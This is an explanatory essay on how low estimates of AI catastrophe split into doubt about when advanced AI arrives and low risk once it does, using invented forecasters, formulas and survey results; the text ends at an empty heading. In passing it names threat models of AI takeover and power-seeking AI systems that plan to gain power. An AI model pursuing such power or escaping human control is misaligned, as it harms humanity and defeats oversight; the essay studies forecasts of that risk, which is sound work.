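# Low Estimates of AI Catastrophe: How Much Is Doubt About Timelines and How Much Is Low Conditional Risk

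## Two different reasons for a low estimate of AI catastrophe

An estimate of AI catastrophe is someone's probability that artificial intelligence will kill a large part of humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, usually by a stated date. People in AI research often call it P(doom). Published estimates range from a small fraction of 1% to near-certainty. A low estimate can come from doubt that sufficiently advanced AI will exist by the stated date, or from confidence that such AI would be fairly safe, and readers cannot tell which from the number alone.

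Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, both put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 at 1%. Ada thinks advanced AI is very unlikely to exist by then and gives it a 2% chance. If it did exist, she would put the chance of catastrophe at 50%, and 2% times 50% is 1%. Ben gives advanced AI a 95% chance of existing by then, but he thinks people would almost certainly handle it. He puts the chance of catastrophe if it exists at about 1.05%, and 95% times 1.05% is about 1%.

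If advanced AI arrives and neither of them learns anything else about how dangerous it is, Ada's estimate rises from 1% to 50%, while Ben's rises from 1% to 1.05%. Ada's estimate would also rise before arrival was certain. If a run of impressive systems persuaded her that the chance of arrival was 10%, her risk estimate would become 5%, and at a 50% chance it would become 25%. Evidence that advanced AI is coming can barely raise Ben's estimate. Describing both of them as "not very worried" would therefore miss how dangerous Ada thinks advanced AI would be.

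Ada's 2% and Ben's 95% are timeline factors, meaning the probability that advanced AI, under a stated definition, exists by a stated date. Ada's 50% and Ben's 1% are conditional risks, meaning the probability of a stated catastrophe given that advanced AI has arrived. They share an overall estimate of 1%, which is not conditional on advanced AI arriving.

### What arrives, and what counts as a catastrophe

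"Advanced AI" needs a definition before anyone can estimate its probability. Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive work. Because AGI is defined by its abilities rather than its effects, a system could in principle qualify as AGI for years before the economy looked any different.

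Forecasters need a test for whether transformative AI has arrived, and they use different ones. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people, 80 of them superforecasters (people with a proven record on short-range forecasting questions), made and argued over long-range predictions. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports that a follow-up survey counted transformative AI as having arrived if world GDP in some year exceeded 115% of the highest figure for any earlier year. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term for AI that could take over the world and would at least double the pace of science, according to Wiblin (2026), in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*. An AI could meet Ord's definition without raising GDP enough to meet the survey's.

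The word "catastrophe" also has several meanings. The tournament counted any fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. An existential catastrophe is either extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential, such as a collapse of civilization with no recovery, or a world in which people live on but AI systems decide everything that matters. The relevant surveys define a global catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, which today would be over 800 million people. Either of these last two can happen without the other. A plague that killed a billion people and left the rest to rebuild would be only a global catastrophe, and a permanent loss of control to AI systems in which nobody died would be only an existential one.

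Estimates depend heavily on how catastrophe is defined. The tournament's superforecasters gave a median of 2.13% for a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 and 0.38% for extinction, while its AI experts gave 12% and 3%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts in late 2025, used a looser definition. Its examples of a catastrophic outcome included more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in damage, which a single bad hurricane can cause. Under a business-as-usual scenario, the experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks a greater than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years, which is not comparable to a 10% chance of extinction.

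### What kind of number this is

No one can count past AI catastrophes and work out a frequency. The figures are subjective probabilities, which express how confident a person is. The usual way to give them meaning is through betting: someone who puts an event at 10% should be equally willing to buy or to sell, for ten cents, a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens. Nick Beckstead, who published his own figures for a philanthropic fund in 2022, took up the question of whether they rested on detailed models with strong empirical support. He answered no, and added: "They are what we would consider fair betting odds." (On extinction, of course, nobody could collect.)

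Some people think that putting a probability on AI catastrophe does more harm than good. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that no validated method exists for producing these estimates, and that putting a percentage on a vague fear makes it look firmer than it is. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, objects on more practical grounds that forecasters normally set a measurable outcome and a deadline and then wait, which does not work well when the outcome is human extinction.

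Both objections seem valid but limited, and they don't apply equally to the two factors. People can agree on a test for advanced AI, wait, and find out who was right about its arrival, but they can't check the conditional risk that way, at least not in time to use the answer. Splitting the estimate separates the part that people can eventually check from the part that remains a matter of judgment. It also lets others check whether someone's estimates are consistent. Someone who puts the overall risk at 1% and the chance of arrival at 2% is committed to a conditional risk of 50%, whether or not they meant to be.

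Surveys complicate this further because they usually report the median estimate, which can differ greatly from the mean. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that their median answer was 5% and their mean was 16.2%. A minority of high answers raised the mean but had little effect on the median. Individual estimates can also vary widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* cites a December 2024 survey of researchers in which the 25th percentile was 1%, the median 10%, and the 75th percentile 25%.

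A median can also hide the difference between Ada and Ben. If a panel has fifty people like Ada and fifty like Ben, its median estimate is 1%, which matches every member's own estimate. Once advanced AI arrives, half the panel puts the risk of catastrophe at 50% and half puts it at about 1%. The median is then near 25%, although no member gives that estimate.

### Ord, the Future Fund and Open Philanthropy

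Ord split his own estimate this way when he published *The Precipice* in 2020. The book gives about a one in ten chance that unaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals conflict with human values, causes an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. In the 80,000 Hours interview *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, he broke that figure into about a 50% chance that people create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and an 80% chance that humanity then stays in charge of its future. The conditional risk is therefore 20%, which multiplied by 50% gives 10%. That 10% is the chance that humanity loses control of its future. Ord did not claim that AI would drive humanity extinct, since even an AI that had gone badly wrong might keep people around.

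Ord based the 50% on the views of AI researchers. Nautilus' *Superintelligent, Amoral, and Out of Control* (2020), an extract from his book, cites a 2016 survey whose respondents on average gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2061. The chance over a full century should therefore be above 50%, so Ord's first factor looks cautious given his own source. He had less evidence for the 20%. He pointed out that the people trying to align AI with human values found the work extremely difficult and were not very hopeful.

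Ord also told 80,000 Hours that a critic who said 2% would not be so far from him, and that the two should probably act in much the same way. That may be true of the overall figures, but the critic could reach 2% either by keeping Ord's even odds of arrival and cutting the conditional risk to 4%, or by keeping his conditional risk of 20% and cutting the chance of arrival to 10%. After arrival, the second critic would agree with Ord that the risk was 20%, while the first would still put it at 4%.

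Ord's view of the timing has since changed a lot. Wiblin reports that in July 2026 Ord's median date for transformative AI was 2038, with an 80% interval of about three years to more than a hundred years away.

In September 2022 the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund attached to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for analysis that changed its mind about AI. Its announcement gave separate probabilities for when AGI would arrive and how dangerous it would be, which a footnote described as Beckstead's personal figures. He gave a 20% chance of AGI by January 2043 and 60% by January 2100. If AGI arrived by 2070, he gave a 15% chance that humanity would go extinct or drastically curtail its potential because it lost control of AGI. He defined AGI as having arrived when, for any job a person can do, some computer program can do it for $25 an hour or less, or when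 AI brings about an equally profound transformation. An entrant could win the top prize by moving either the 2043 figure or the conditional risk below 3% or above 75%. FTX went bankrupt within two months, and Beckstead added a note that the fund would very probably never pay the prizes.

The probabilities in that list are for different dates, so they cannot be multiplied directly. A straight line from 20% in 2043 to 60% in 2100 gives about a 39% chance of AGI by 2070. Multiplying that by the 15% conditional risk gives 5.8%, which matches the overall estimate that Hadshar lists for the fund. Beckstead described a curve with roughly twice as much weight on the early years as on the last ones, which gives about a 42% chance of AGI by 2070 and an overall estimate of a little over 6%.

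Open Philanthropy (2023), a large grantmaker, revived the idea the next year as its AI Worldviews Contest, with $225,000 in prizes. Each essay had to address only one of two questions. The first was the probability that AGI would exist by January 1, 2043. The second was the probability that, if AGI existed by 2070, humanity would then suffer an existential catastrophe through loss of control over an AGI system. Open Philanthropy defined AGI roughly as AI that people can quickly and cheaply train to do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less. The judges' own answers ranged from about 10% to 45% on the first question and from about 5% to 50% on the second. The highest estimate of conditional risk was therefore about ten times the lowest, while the highest timeline estimate was about four and a half times the lowest, even within one organization with a shared body of research that included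 Joe Carlsmith's division of the risk into six premises.

Outside the contest, Open Philanthropy gave $75,000 to the Forecasting Research Institute for its tournament, whose results it called "the best recent challenge to our AI worldview". The superforecasters' 0.38% estimate for extinction by 2100 does challenge that view, but on its own it doesn't show whether they doubted the timeline or the danger.

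### Public estimates in 2026

Current estimates vary widely. At the high end, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute told Scripps News, for *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, that the death of everyone is "the most likely outcome". *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts extinction at about 50% without giving a date, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly puts it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, set off a public row in September by putting extinction within a decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* lists him alongside Elon Musk, who has gone as high as 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei,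 who in 2025 gave a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", a much vaguer outcome. The Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but added that nobody knows how to make one, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. Language models also answer about 10%, though *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) warns that they are probably echoing published polls. The AI forecasters in a project called the Automatic AI Risks Outlook are at the low end, though they may be echoing polls too. Harford reports that they put the chance of AI killing around a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050.

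Few forecasters give the two factors behind their estimates, but a high estimate still sets a minimum for both. If only advanced AI could cause the catastrophe, neither factor can be lower than the overall estimate, so Hubinger must put both the chance that such AI arrives within ten years and the conditional risk above 10%. A 1% estimate doesn't narrow the factors in this way, since it is consistent with Ada's view, Ben's and everything between them. We therefore need to ask how many of the low estimates are low mainly because the forecaster doubted that advanced AI would arrive in time, and what risk those estimates imply for someone who now regards its arrival as nearly certain.

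## The formula, and how to tell which factor makes an estimate low

Ada and Ben each reached 1% by multiplying a timeline factor by a conditional risk. That calculation assumes that only advanced AI could cause the catastrophe, but someone might use a chatbot far short of AGI to help design a virus. If the virus killed a tenth of humanity, AI would have contributed to a global catastrophe before advanced AI existed. Leaving that possibility out of the formula makes a forecaster's conditional risk look higher than it is.

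### Risk from AI that falls short of the definition

Take a date, such as 2100, and a definition of advanced AI. By 2100 advanced AI will either have arrived or not, and an AI catastrophe could happen in either case. The probability that advanced AI arrives and a catastrophe happens is the timeline factor times the conditional risk, T × R. The probability that it doesn't arrive is 1 − T. Let L, the leftover risk, be the probability of an AI catastrophe if it doesn't arrive. The overall estimate is then

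P = T × R + (1 − T) × L

This formula is an instance of the law of total probability. It holds even if arrival and danger aren't independent, because R is already the risk given arrival.

Suppose a forecaster gives advanced AI a 10% chance of arriving by 2100 and puts the overall risk of catastrophe at 1%. Dividing 1% by 10% implies a conditional risk of 10%. But suppose she also thinks weaker systems have a 0.5% chance of causing the catastrophe if advanced AI doesn't arrive. The leftover term is then 90% × 0.5% = 0.45%, which leaves 0.55 percentage points of her 1% for advanced AI. Her conditional risk is therefore 0.55% ÷ 10% = 5.5%, a little over half the 10% that simple division gave.

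Since L can't be negative, the implied conditional risk from plain division is a ceiling on R. If it comes out above 100%, the forecaster must either think weaker AI is dangerous or have given inconsistent answers. For example, someone who puts arrival at 2% and the overall risk at 5% has an implied conditional risk of 250%. Even if advanced AI were certain to cause a catastrophe, L would have to be about 3%.

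The leftover term is zero if the question counts only catastrophes caused by advanced AI, as Open Philanthropy's did when it asked about loss of control over an AGI system. Otherwise it is safe to drop when (1 − T) × L is small compared with P. Even a small L can matter if P is also small. If T is 10% and P is 1%, an L of 0.01% lowers the conditional risk only from 10% to 9.9%. But if T is 1% and P is 0.02%, the same L accounts for half the overall estimate and lowers the conditional risk from 2% to 1%. The lowest estimates are most likely to have this problem, because people who give them often put T very low.

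The size of L also depends on both definitions. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, set L to zero by assuming that AI poses no existential risk if transformative AI fails to arrive within the chosen period. But they define transformative AI as AI that performs every economically valuable task better than people do, so a system that outperformed people at only 95% of those tasks wouldn't qualify. It seems odd to assume that such a system poses no existential risk. Growiec and Prettner acknowledge that their focus on AI takeover leaves out accidents and deliberate misuse. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, argue that more limited systems can create serious control problems if people deploy them widely enough or connect them to important decisions, and that people can do severe harm with AI that has little autonomy.

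They also argue that severe harm falls far short of extinction, since people live all over the world and some would probably adapt. L should therefore be much smaller for extinction than for a global catastrophe, and the difference should be larger still when the threshold is a million deaths. Setting L to zero seems tolerable for extinction unless T is tiny, but it could be badly wrong for a million deaths, because weaker AI might account for most of that estimate.

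Researchers can ask forecasters for L instead of guessing it. For *Conditional Trees* (2024), McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters about events that would change their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100. The formula relates each event's probability to the risk if it happens, the risk if it doesn't, and the overall risk. Any three of these normally determine the fourth. The interviewers asked for the overall risk and the risk if the event happened, but not for the event's probability, P(c). "In retrospect, we also should have asked for P(c)!" they wrote. When they later surveyed eight superforecasters, they asked for the risk both with and without each event.

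### Why both dates matter

People often give an estimate without a date, or without making clear whether it assumes that advanced AI has arrived. The essay *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of the term's meanings: the chance that AI kills everyone within five to ten years, within 80 to 200 years, shortly after AGI arrives, or shortly after superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) arrives. The first two are overall estimates with different deadlines, and the last two are conditional risks.

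Using different dates for the two probabilities can hide a high conditional risk. Suppose someone gives a 1% chance of catastrophe by 2050, a 10% chance that advanced AI arrives by 2050, and a 50% chance that it arrives by 2100. Dividing the 1% by the 10% gives a conditional risk of 10%. Dividing it by the 50% gives 2%, which isn't the person's conditional risk for either date.

Using one date throughout avoids that mistake, but the conditional risk then covers only the time between arrival and that date. Suppose advanced AI arrives between 2050 and 2100, with every year equally likely, and has a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe exactly 25 years later. If it arrives after 2075, any catastrophe comes after 2100, so the conditional risk by 2100 is only 10%. Multiplying T by 20% would give twice the correct estimate for 2100. A forecaster who gives a low conditional risk for a fixed year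 may expect any catastrophe to come after that year.

Surveys sometimes deliberately use different dates for AGI's arrival and for catastrophe. Carlsmith (2023), in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, reports on a project in which the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters about his argument. In a supplementary set of questions, the superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070 and, if it arrived by then, a 6% chance of an existential catastrophe from out-of-control AGI by 2200. Multiplying those gives 2.4%, which is roughly the chance that AGI arrives by 2070 and causes a catastrophe by 2200. It isn't their risk by 2070, because the catastrophe could come up to 130 years later. It also isn't their full risk by 2200, because AGI might arrive in 2090 and cause a catastrophe in 2150. With these two dates, the formula counts that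 case in the leftover term, L, because AGI had not arrived by 2070. Dropping L could therefore leave out a large part of the total risk.

### Why a group's medians need not multiply

Everything so far applies to one person's probabilities. Multiplying a group's median answers can give a number far from its median overall estimate, even if every member is perfectly consistent. Here is a panel of three, with no leftover risk:

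| | Timeline factor (T) | Conditional risk (R) | Overall estimate (P) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecaster 1 | 10% | 50% | 5% |
| Forecaster 2 | 90% | 5% | 4.5% |
| Forecaster 3 | 10% | 5% | 0.5% |
| Median | 10% | 5% | 4.5% |

The median timeline factor times the median conditional risk is 0.5%, a ninth of the median overall estimate. The product can also be too high. If Forecaster 3 answered 90% and 50% instead, the medians would become 90% and 50%, with a product of 45%, while the median overall estimate would be 5%. These mismatches arise because the forecaster with the median answer on timelines may not have the median answer on risk.

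Carlsmith found a gap of this kind in Good Judgment's results. The superforecasters' overall estimate for his argument was 1%, but multiplying their medians for its six premises gives about 0.2%.

Dividing medians is no more reliable than multiplying them. In the panel above, the median overall estimate divided by the median timeline factor is 45%, even though two of the three forecasters put the conditional risk at 5%. Calculating each person's conditional risk before taking the median avoids this problem, but it requires individual answers. If a survey publishes only medians, the conditional risk they imply is at best a rough guide.

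Means don't multiply in general either. The mean of a product equals the product of the means plus the covariance, which is positive if people who give a high value for one factor tend to do so for the other. If the people who expect advanced AI soonest also think it most dangerous, multiplying the means gives too low a figure. McCaslin and colleagues had the impression that interviewees with shorter timelines gave higher risk estimates, but those were overall estimates, which shorter timelines would raise even if everyone agreed on the conditional risk. Geometric means do multiply exactly, but a single answer of zero makes the group's geometric mean zero.

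Individual forecasters can also be inconsistent. *Scalable Algorithms for Aggregating Disparate Forecasts of Probability* gives the example of a judge who assigns a 60% probability to two things both being true and 0% to one of them being true. Averaging his answers with those of other judges can make the group's forecast inconsistent too. Long chains of premises may encourage such mistakes, because forecasters have to assume at each step that all the earlier premises are true. Good Judgment's survey asked participants whether the product of their answers differed much from the overall probability they would otherwise have given.

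### Timeline share

"Low mainly because of timelines" can mean several things, and these meanings can conflict. Clara, another invented forecaster, gives advanced AI a 20% chance of arriving by 2100 and puts the conditional risk at 6%. She thinks weaker AI poses no risk of catastrophe, so her overall estimate is 1.2%.

One way to measure how much each factor lowers an estimate is to start from 100% and count how many times the factor halves it. One halving gives 50%, two give 25%, and about 6.6 give 1%. In Ada's 1% estimate, her 2% chance of arrival accounts for 5.6 halvings and her 50% conditional risk accounts for one. Timelines therefore account for about 85% of the halvings in her estimate and about 1% of those in Ben's.

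Logarithms count halvings, and they turn a product into a sum. If L is zero, then P = T × R, and taking natural logarithms of both sides gives

ln P = ln T + ln R

The timeline share is ln T / ln P, and the conditional risk accounts for the rest. Any logarithm base gives the same share. Clara's timeline share is ln 0.20 / ln 0.012, or 36%, so her estimate is low mainly because she thinks advanced AI would be fairly safe.

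With logarithms, each factor's contribution is the same whichever factor comes first, whereas with percentage points it depends on the order. Ada's estimate is 99 points below certainty. If her 2% chance of arrival comes first, it accounts for 98 of those points and the conditional risk for one. If the conditional risk comes first, it accounts for 50 points and the chance of arrival for 49. Nothing about Ada's beliefs favors one order over the other.

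If weaker AI does add to the risk, the calculation should use T × R instead of P. The forecaster with a 10% chance of arrival and an overall estimate of 1% seems to have a timeline share of 50%. Removing the 0.45% that she attributes to weaker AI lowers the share to 44%.

### Setting the timeline factor to one

A more direct approach is to suppose that advanced AI is certain to arrive and recalculate the estimate. If T is 1, the leftover term disappears and P equals R. This test requires choosing a threshold for high risk. One convenient choice is 5%, which was also the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues. Clara's estimate rises from 1.2% to 6%, which is over that threshold, so by this test doubt about timelines keeps her estimate low, although her timeline share suggested the opposite. Her estimate would not cross a threshold of 10%.

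As with Ada and Ben, two similar estimates can change by very different amounts if transformative AI becomes more likely to arrive. Growiec and Prettner made up sets of probabilities that reproduce well-known public estimates, and they warn against attributing the values to the people who gave those estimates. One set, "Radically Agnostic", gives transformative AI a 50% chance of arriving and produces an overall risk of 19%. Another, "Machines of Loving Grace", treats its arrival as certain and produces 20%. If arrival became certain, the first estimate would roughly double, to 37.5%, while the second would stay at 20%.

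McCaslin and colleagues wanted to interview people with every combination of short or long timelines and high or low risk, and they counted anyone who gave more than a 10% chance of extinction by 2100 as high-risk. Suppose Ada's and Clara's estimates were for extinction, and both expected advanced AI more than 30 years from now, if at all. Both would fall into the long-timelines, low-risk group, although only Ada would count as high-risk once advanced AI had arrived.

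### Comparing two forecasters

People also talk about timelines in order to explain why two forecasters disagree. If L is zero for both, dividing one overall estimate by the other and taking logarithms gives

ln(P1/P2) = ln(T1/T2) + ln(R1/R2)

The left side is the gap between their estimates, and the right side splits that gap into a part from timelines and a part from conditional risk.

Dan gives advanced AI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100 and puts the conditional risk at 7.5%, so his overall estimate is 6%, five times Clara's. His chance of arrival is four times hers and his conditional risk is 1.25 times hers, so timelines account for ln 4 / ln 5, or 86%, of the gap on a log scale. To settle their disagreement, Clara and Dan should mostly argue about when advanced AI will arrive.

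Eve gives a 25% chance of arrival and a conditional risk of 48%, for an overall estimate of 12%. Her estimate is ten times Clara's, but timelines account for only about 10% of the gap. Clara's own numbers are the same in both comparisons, so it makes sense to say that timelines make an estimate low only if we also say whose estimates we are comparing it with. The shares can also be below 0% or above 100% if one forecaster has the higher timeline factor and the other has the higher conditional risk. In the extreme case of Ada and Ben, the overall estimates are equal, so there is no gap to split, even though they disagree enormously about both factors.

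### Why the tests can disagree

Clara's timeline share is under half, but her estimate rises above 5% if arrival becomes certain, and timelines explain most of her disagreement with Dan and little of her disagreement with Eve. These results are all correct because they measure different things. The timeline share shows why her estimate is so far below certainty. Setting T to one shows how worried she would be once advanced AI had arrived. Comparing her estimate with another person's shows what the two of them would need to discuss.

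With no leftover risk, the timeline share is above half when T is smaller than the square root of P, and the estimate crosses 5% when T is smaller than P divided by 5%. The timeline share and the 5% threshold therefore give different results when T is between those two values.

| Overall estimate | Timeline share is above half if T is below | Certain arrival raises the estimate above 5% if T is below |
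|---|---|---|
| 1.2% (Clara's) | 11% | 24% |
| 1% | 10% | 20% |
| 0.25% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 0.2% |

At an overall estimate of 0.25%, which is 5% squared, the two always agree. Above that, the conditional risk can exceed 5% even though the timeline share is under half, as in Clara's case. Below it, the timeline share can be over half even though the conditional risk is under 5%. For example, someone who gives a 0.1% chance of arrival and a conditional risk of 2% has a timeline share of 64%, but would still put the risk at only 2% if advanced AI were certain to arrive.

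Nuclear engineers have a similar problem when they rank the parts of a reactor by importance. In a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Vesely, Davis, Denning and Saltos defined two measures. A safety feature's risk reduction worth is how much improving it could lower the risk, and its risk achievement worth is how much the risk would rise if it failed. They recommended the first for choosing what to improve and the second for choosing what most needs to stay reliable. The NRC's *Importance Measures Derived from Probabilistic Risk Assessments* cautions that such measures give different insights depending on how analysts define them.

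For the arrival of advanced AI, risk achievement worth is R divided by P. With no leftover risk, that equals 1 divided by T, which is 50 for Ada, 5 for Clara and about 1.05 for Ben. Because this multiple depends only on T, Clara's estimate would still rise fivefold if her conditional risk were 0.006% instead of 6%, but it would rise only to 0.006%. So it's better to compare the new estimate with a threshold than to report how many times larger it has become.

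McCaslin and colleagues use another measure, "value of information", which also takes into account how likely the event is. It is how much a forecaster expects to learn about extinction from finding out whether some other event happens, as a percentage of what she would learn from being told whether extinction will happen. For the question of whether advanced AI arrives by 2100, their formula gives about 75% for Ada, 30% for Clara and under 1% for Ben. The measure puts the three in the same order as the timeline share does, but it has no threshold and doesn't show how much of an estimate's lowness timelines explain.

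### What logarithms hide

Logarithms suit a product because they treat every halving alike, but halvings can remove very different amounts of risk. Going from 50% to 25% removes 25 percentage points, while going from 0.002% to 0.001% removes a thousandth of a point. A forecaster who puts both factors at 50% has an overall estimate of 25% and a timeline share of 50%. One who puts both factors at 1% has an overall estimate of 0.01% and the same timeline share. But if advanced AI arrived, the first would put the risk at 50% and the second at 1%. A timeline share therefore needs the conditional risk next to it, or a reader might think these two forecasters hold similar views.

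Very small answers also make the timeline share less reliable, because people find it hard to tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.001% chance, and a survey respondent may type either one to mean "almost certainly not". On a logarithmic scale, that difference is as large as the difference between 10% and 1%. If someone puts the chance of arrival at 10% and the conditional risk at 0.01%, the timeline share is 20%. Changing the conditional risk to 0.001% lowers the share to about 17%, while changing the chance of arrival to 1% instead raises it to about 33%. The conditional risk is 0.01% or less in all three cases. Zero has no logarithm, so anyone who calculates timeline shares for a whole survey has to decide how to handle answers of zero, and should say what they decided.

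## How the probability of advanced AI depends on its definition and date

Every calculation with the formula needs a value for T, and published values for the same year can differ by a factor of more than twenty. In 2022 and 2023, two groups of superforecasters gave four answers for 2070:

| Who answered | What had to be true by 2070 | Median answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good Judgment's superforecasters | It is "possible and financially feasible to build APS systems" | 80% |
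| Good Judgment's superforecasters | AGI exists: AI can do any job for $25 an hour or less, or transforms the world as much as that would | 40% |
| Superforecasters from the 2022 tournament | "Cheap AI systems are fully substitutable for human labor", or transform the world as much as that would | 13% |
| Superforecasters from the 2022 tournament | World GDP in some year exceeds 115% of the highest figure for any earlier year | 3.75% |

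APS is Joe Carlsmith's abbreviation for AI with advanced capabilities, agentic planning and strategic awareness. Roughly, an APS system beats the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science or persuasion. It also makes and carries out plans, and it understands the world well enough to predict how gaining power would affect those plans.

Good Judgment's figures are medians from a final round in May 2023. In that round, the group also gave AGI a 12% chance of arriving by 2043 and a 60% chance by 2100. The tournament figures come from a follow-up survey that 78 superforecasters completed between November 2022 and February 2023, according to Hadshar.

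Within each group, the forecasts depended heavily on the definition. Good Judgment's forecasters thought APS systems twice as likely as AGI. An APS system has to beat people only at certain tasks, and the question required only that somebody could afford to build one, whereas AGI had to exist and be able to do every job. Carlsmith accepted that the two answers were compatible but left open whether the definitions differ enough to explain such a large gap. The tournament group gave full substitution for human labor about 3.5 times the probability it gave 15% growth.

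Differences in definition explain little of the gap between 40% and 13%, because both AGI questions closely follow the definition in Beckstead's *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize*. Good Judgment's forecasters reviewed Carlsmith's argument, questioned one another and could change their answers six months after ChatGPT came out. The tournament's superforecasters answered the follow-up survey alone, with no reward for accuracy, and some may have answered before ChatGPT's release. Any of these differences could have contributed to the gap, as could the choice of forecasters.

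### Answers that differ more than their definitions do

The tournament's superforecasters also answered two other questions about advanced AI during the tournament. Their median probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm that AGI exists was 20.5% by 2050 and 74.8% by 2100, and a straight line between those figures gives about 42% by 2070. For the other question, they forecast when a single AI system would pass four tests, including a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine and learning the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. Their median date was 2060. So superforecasters from one tournament gave advanced AI a probability of under 4% to over 50% by 2070, depending on the question.

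Some of the follow-up answers contradict each other. The follow-up's 23 AI experts gave a 15% chance of transformative AI by 2070, where the term meant only passing the 115% threshold, but a 5% chance that world GDP would pass the same threshold by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters made the same error by a smaller margin, giving 3.75% by 2070 and 3% by 2100. Taking medians can't by itself explain this, because if everyone had given the later date at least as high a probability as the earlier one, the medians would have followed the same order. Perhaps the words "transformative AI" made people think about AI breakthroughs, while the question about GDP made them think about the history of economic growth.

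*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a much larger survey by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, has a similar problem. In October 2023, it asked AI researchers when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Their combined forecast gave a 10% chance of this by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. It asked other researchers when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply, and their forecast reached 10% only by 2037 and 50% by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come close. The definitions therefore don't obviously explain the 69-year gap between the two 50% dates.

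Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap between the two sets of answers, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first had to date the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Picturing such a job could plausibly have led them to give a later date for the automation of all occupations.

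Estimates also depend on how the question is asked. A random half of the surveyed researchers were given probabilities and named the year by which each would be reached, while the other half were given years and estimated the probability for each. For machines that can do every task, the first group's estimates reached 50% in 17 years and the second group's in 34, so a T taken from only one half could be badly off.

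Dates and definitions can also change together. In 2022, eleven members of Samotsvety Forecasting, a group of forecasters with strong track records, gave AGI a 32% chance within twenty years and 73% by 2100. Their individual twenty-year answers ranged from 10% to 70%. By January 2023, the group gave 31% by 2030 and 81% by 2100 for a system that could pass a demanding Turing test against a highly capable person with experts on hand. ChatGPT had come out in the meantime, so it's hard to tell how much of the change came from forecasters revising their views rather than from the new date and definition.

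### Moving a low estimate from one factor to the other

If every AI that meets a strict definition also meets a looser one, the strict definition can't have the higher T. It should usually have the higher R, because AI that meets it is more capable and so better able to do serious harm. Let f be the fraction of the loose definition's probability that also meets the strict one. Then

R(loose) = f × R(strict) + (1 − f) × R(between)

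where R(between) is the risk if AI meets only the loose definition. The loose conditional risk is a weighted average of the other two, so it falls below the strict one whenever the more capable AI is more dangerous. Forecasters do generally think it is. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) is a regular survey of AI experts and forecasters, and in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) its median expert put a global catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 10% after rapid progress and 2% after slow progress.

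The growth test could be an exception. If AI systems took over before any economic boom, world GDP might never pass the threshold, and the formula would count the catastrophe as leftover risk. A long boom might also mean that people had learned to control the systems well enough to use them everywhere, in which case R would be lower under the growth test than under a looser definition.

Suppose another invented forecaster, Fay, puts the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 0.4%. She gives APS systems an 80% chance by then, AGI 40% and 15% growth 3.75%. Ignoring the leftover risk, her estimate splits in three ways:

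| Definition | Timeline factor | Implied conditional risk | Timeline share |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems | 80% | 0.5% | 4% |
| AGI | 40% | 1% | 17% |
| 15% growth | 3.75% | 10.7% | 59% |

Fay's views are the same in every row. In the first row she looks like Ben, who expected advanced AI and thought people would handle it. In the last row she looks more like Ada, and it seems her estimate would rise well above 5% if advanced AI were certain to arrive.

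The last row is probably misleading, because its leftover risk includes the risk from every world with APS systems but without 15% growth. If Fay thinks APS systems are equally dangerous whether or not the economy grows that fast, her conditional risk is 0.5% under the growth test too, and about 95% of her overall estimate belongs in the leftover term. In that case, plain division overstated her conditional risk more than twentyfold.

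This suggests choosing the least demanding definition under which weaker AI would have almost no chance of causing the catastrophe. For an AI takeover, the APS definition seems closer to that than one based on economic growth, since a system could seize power without first speeding up growth. For a pandemic that someone creates with AI's help, even the APS definition may be too strict.

### Forecasts in 2026

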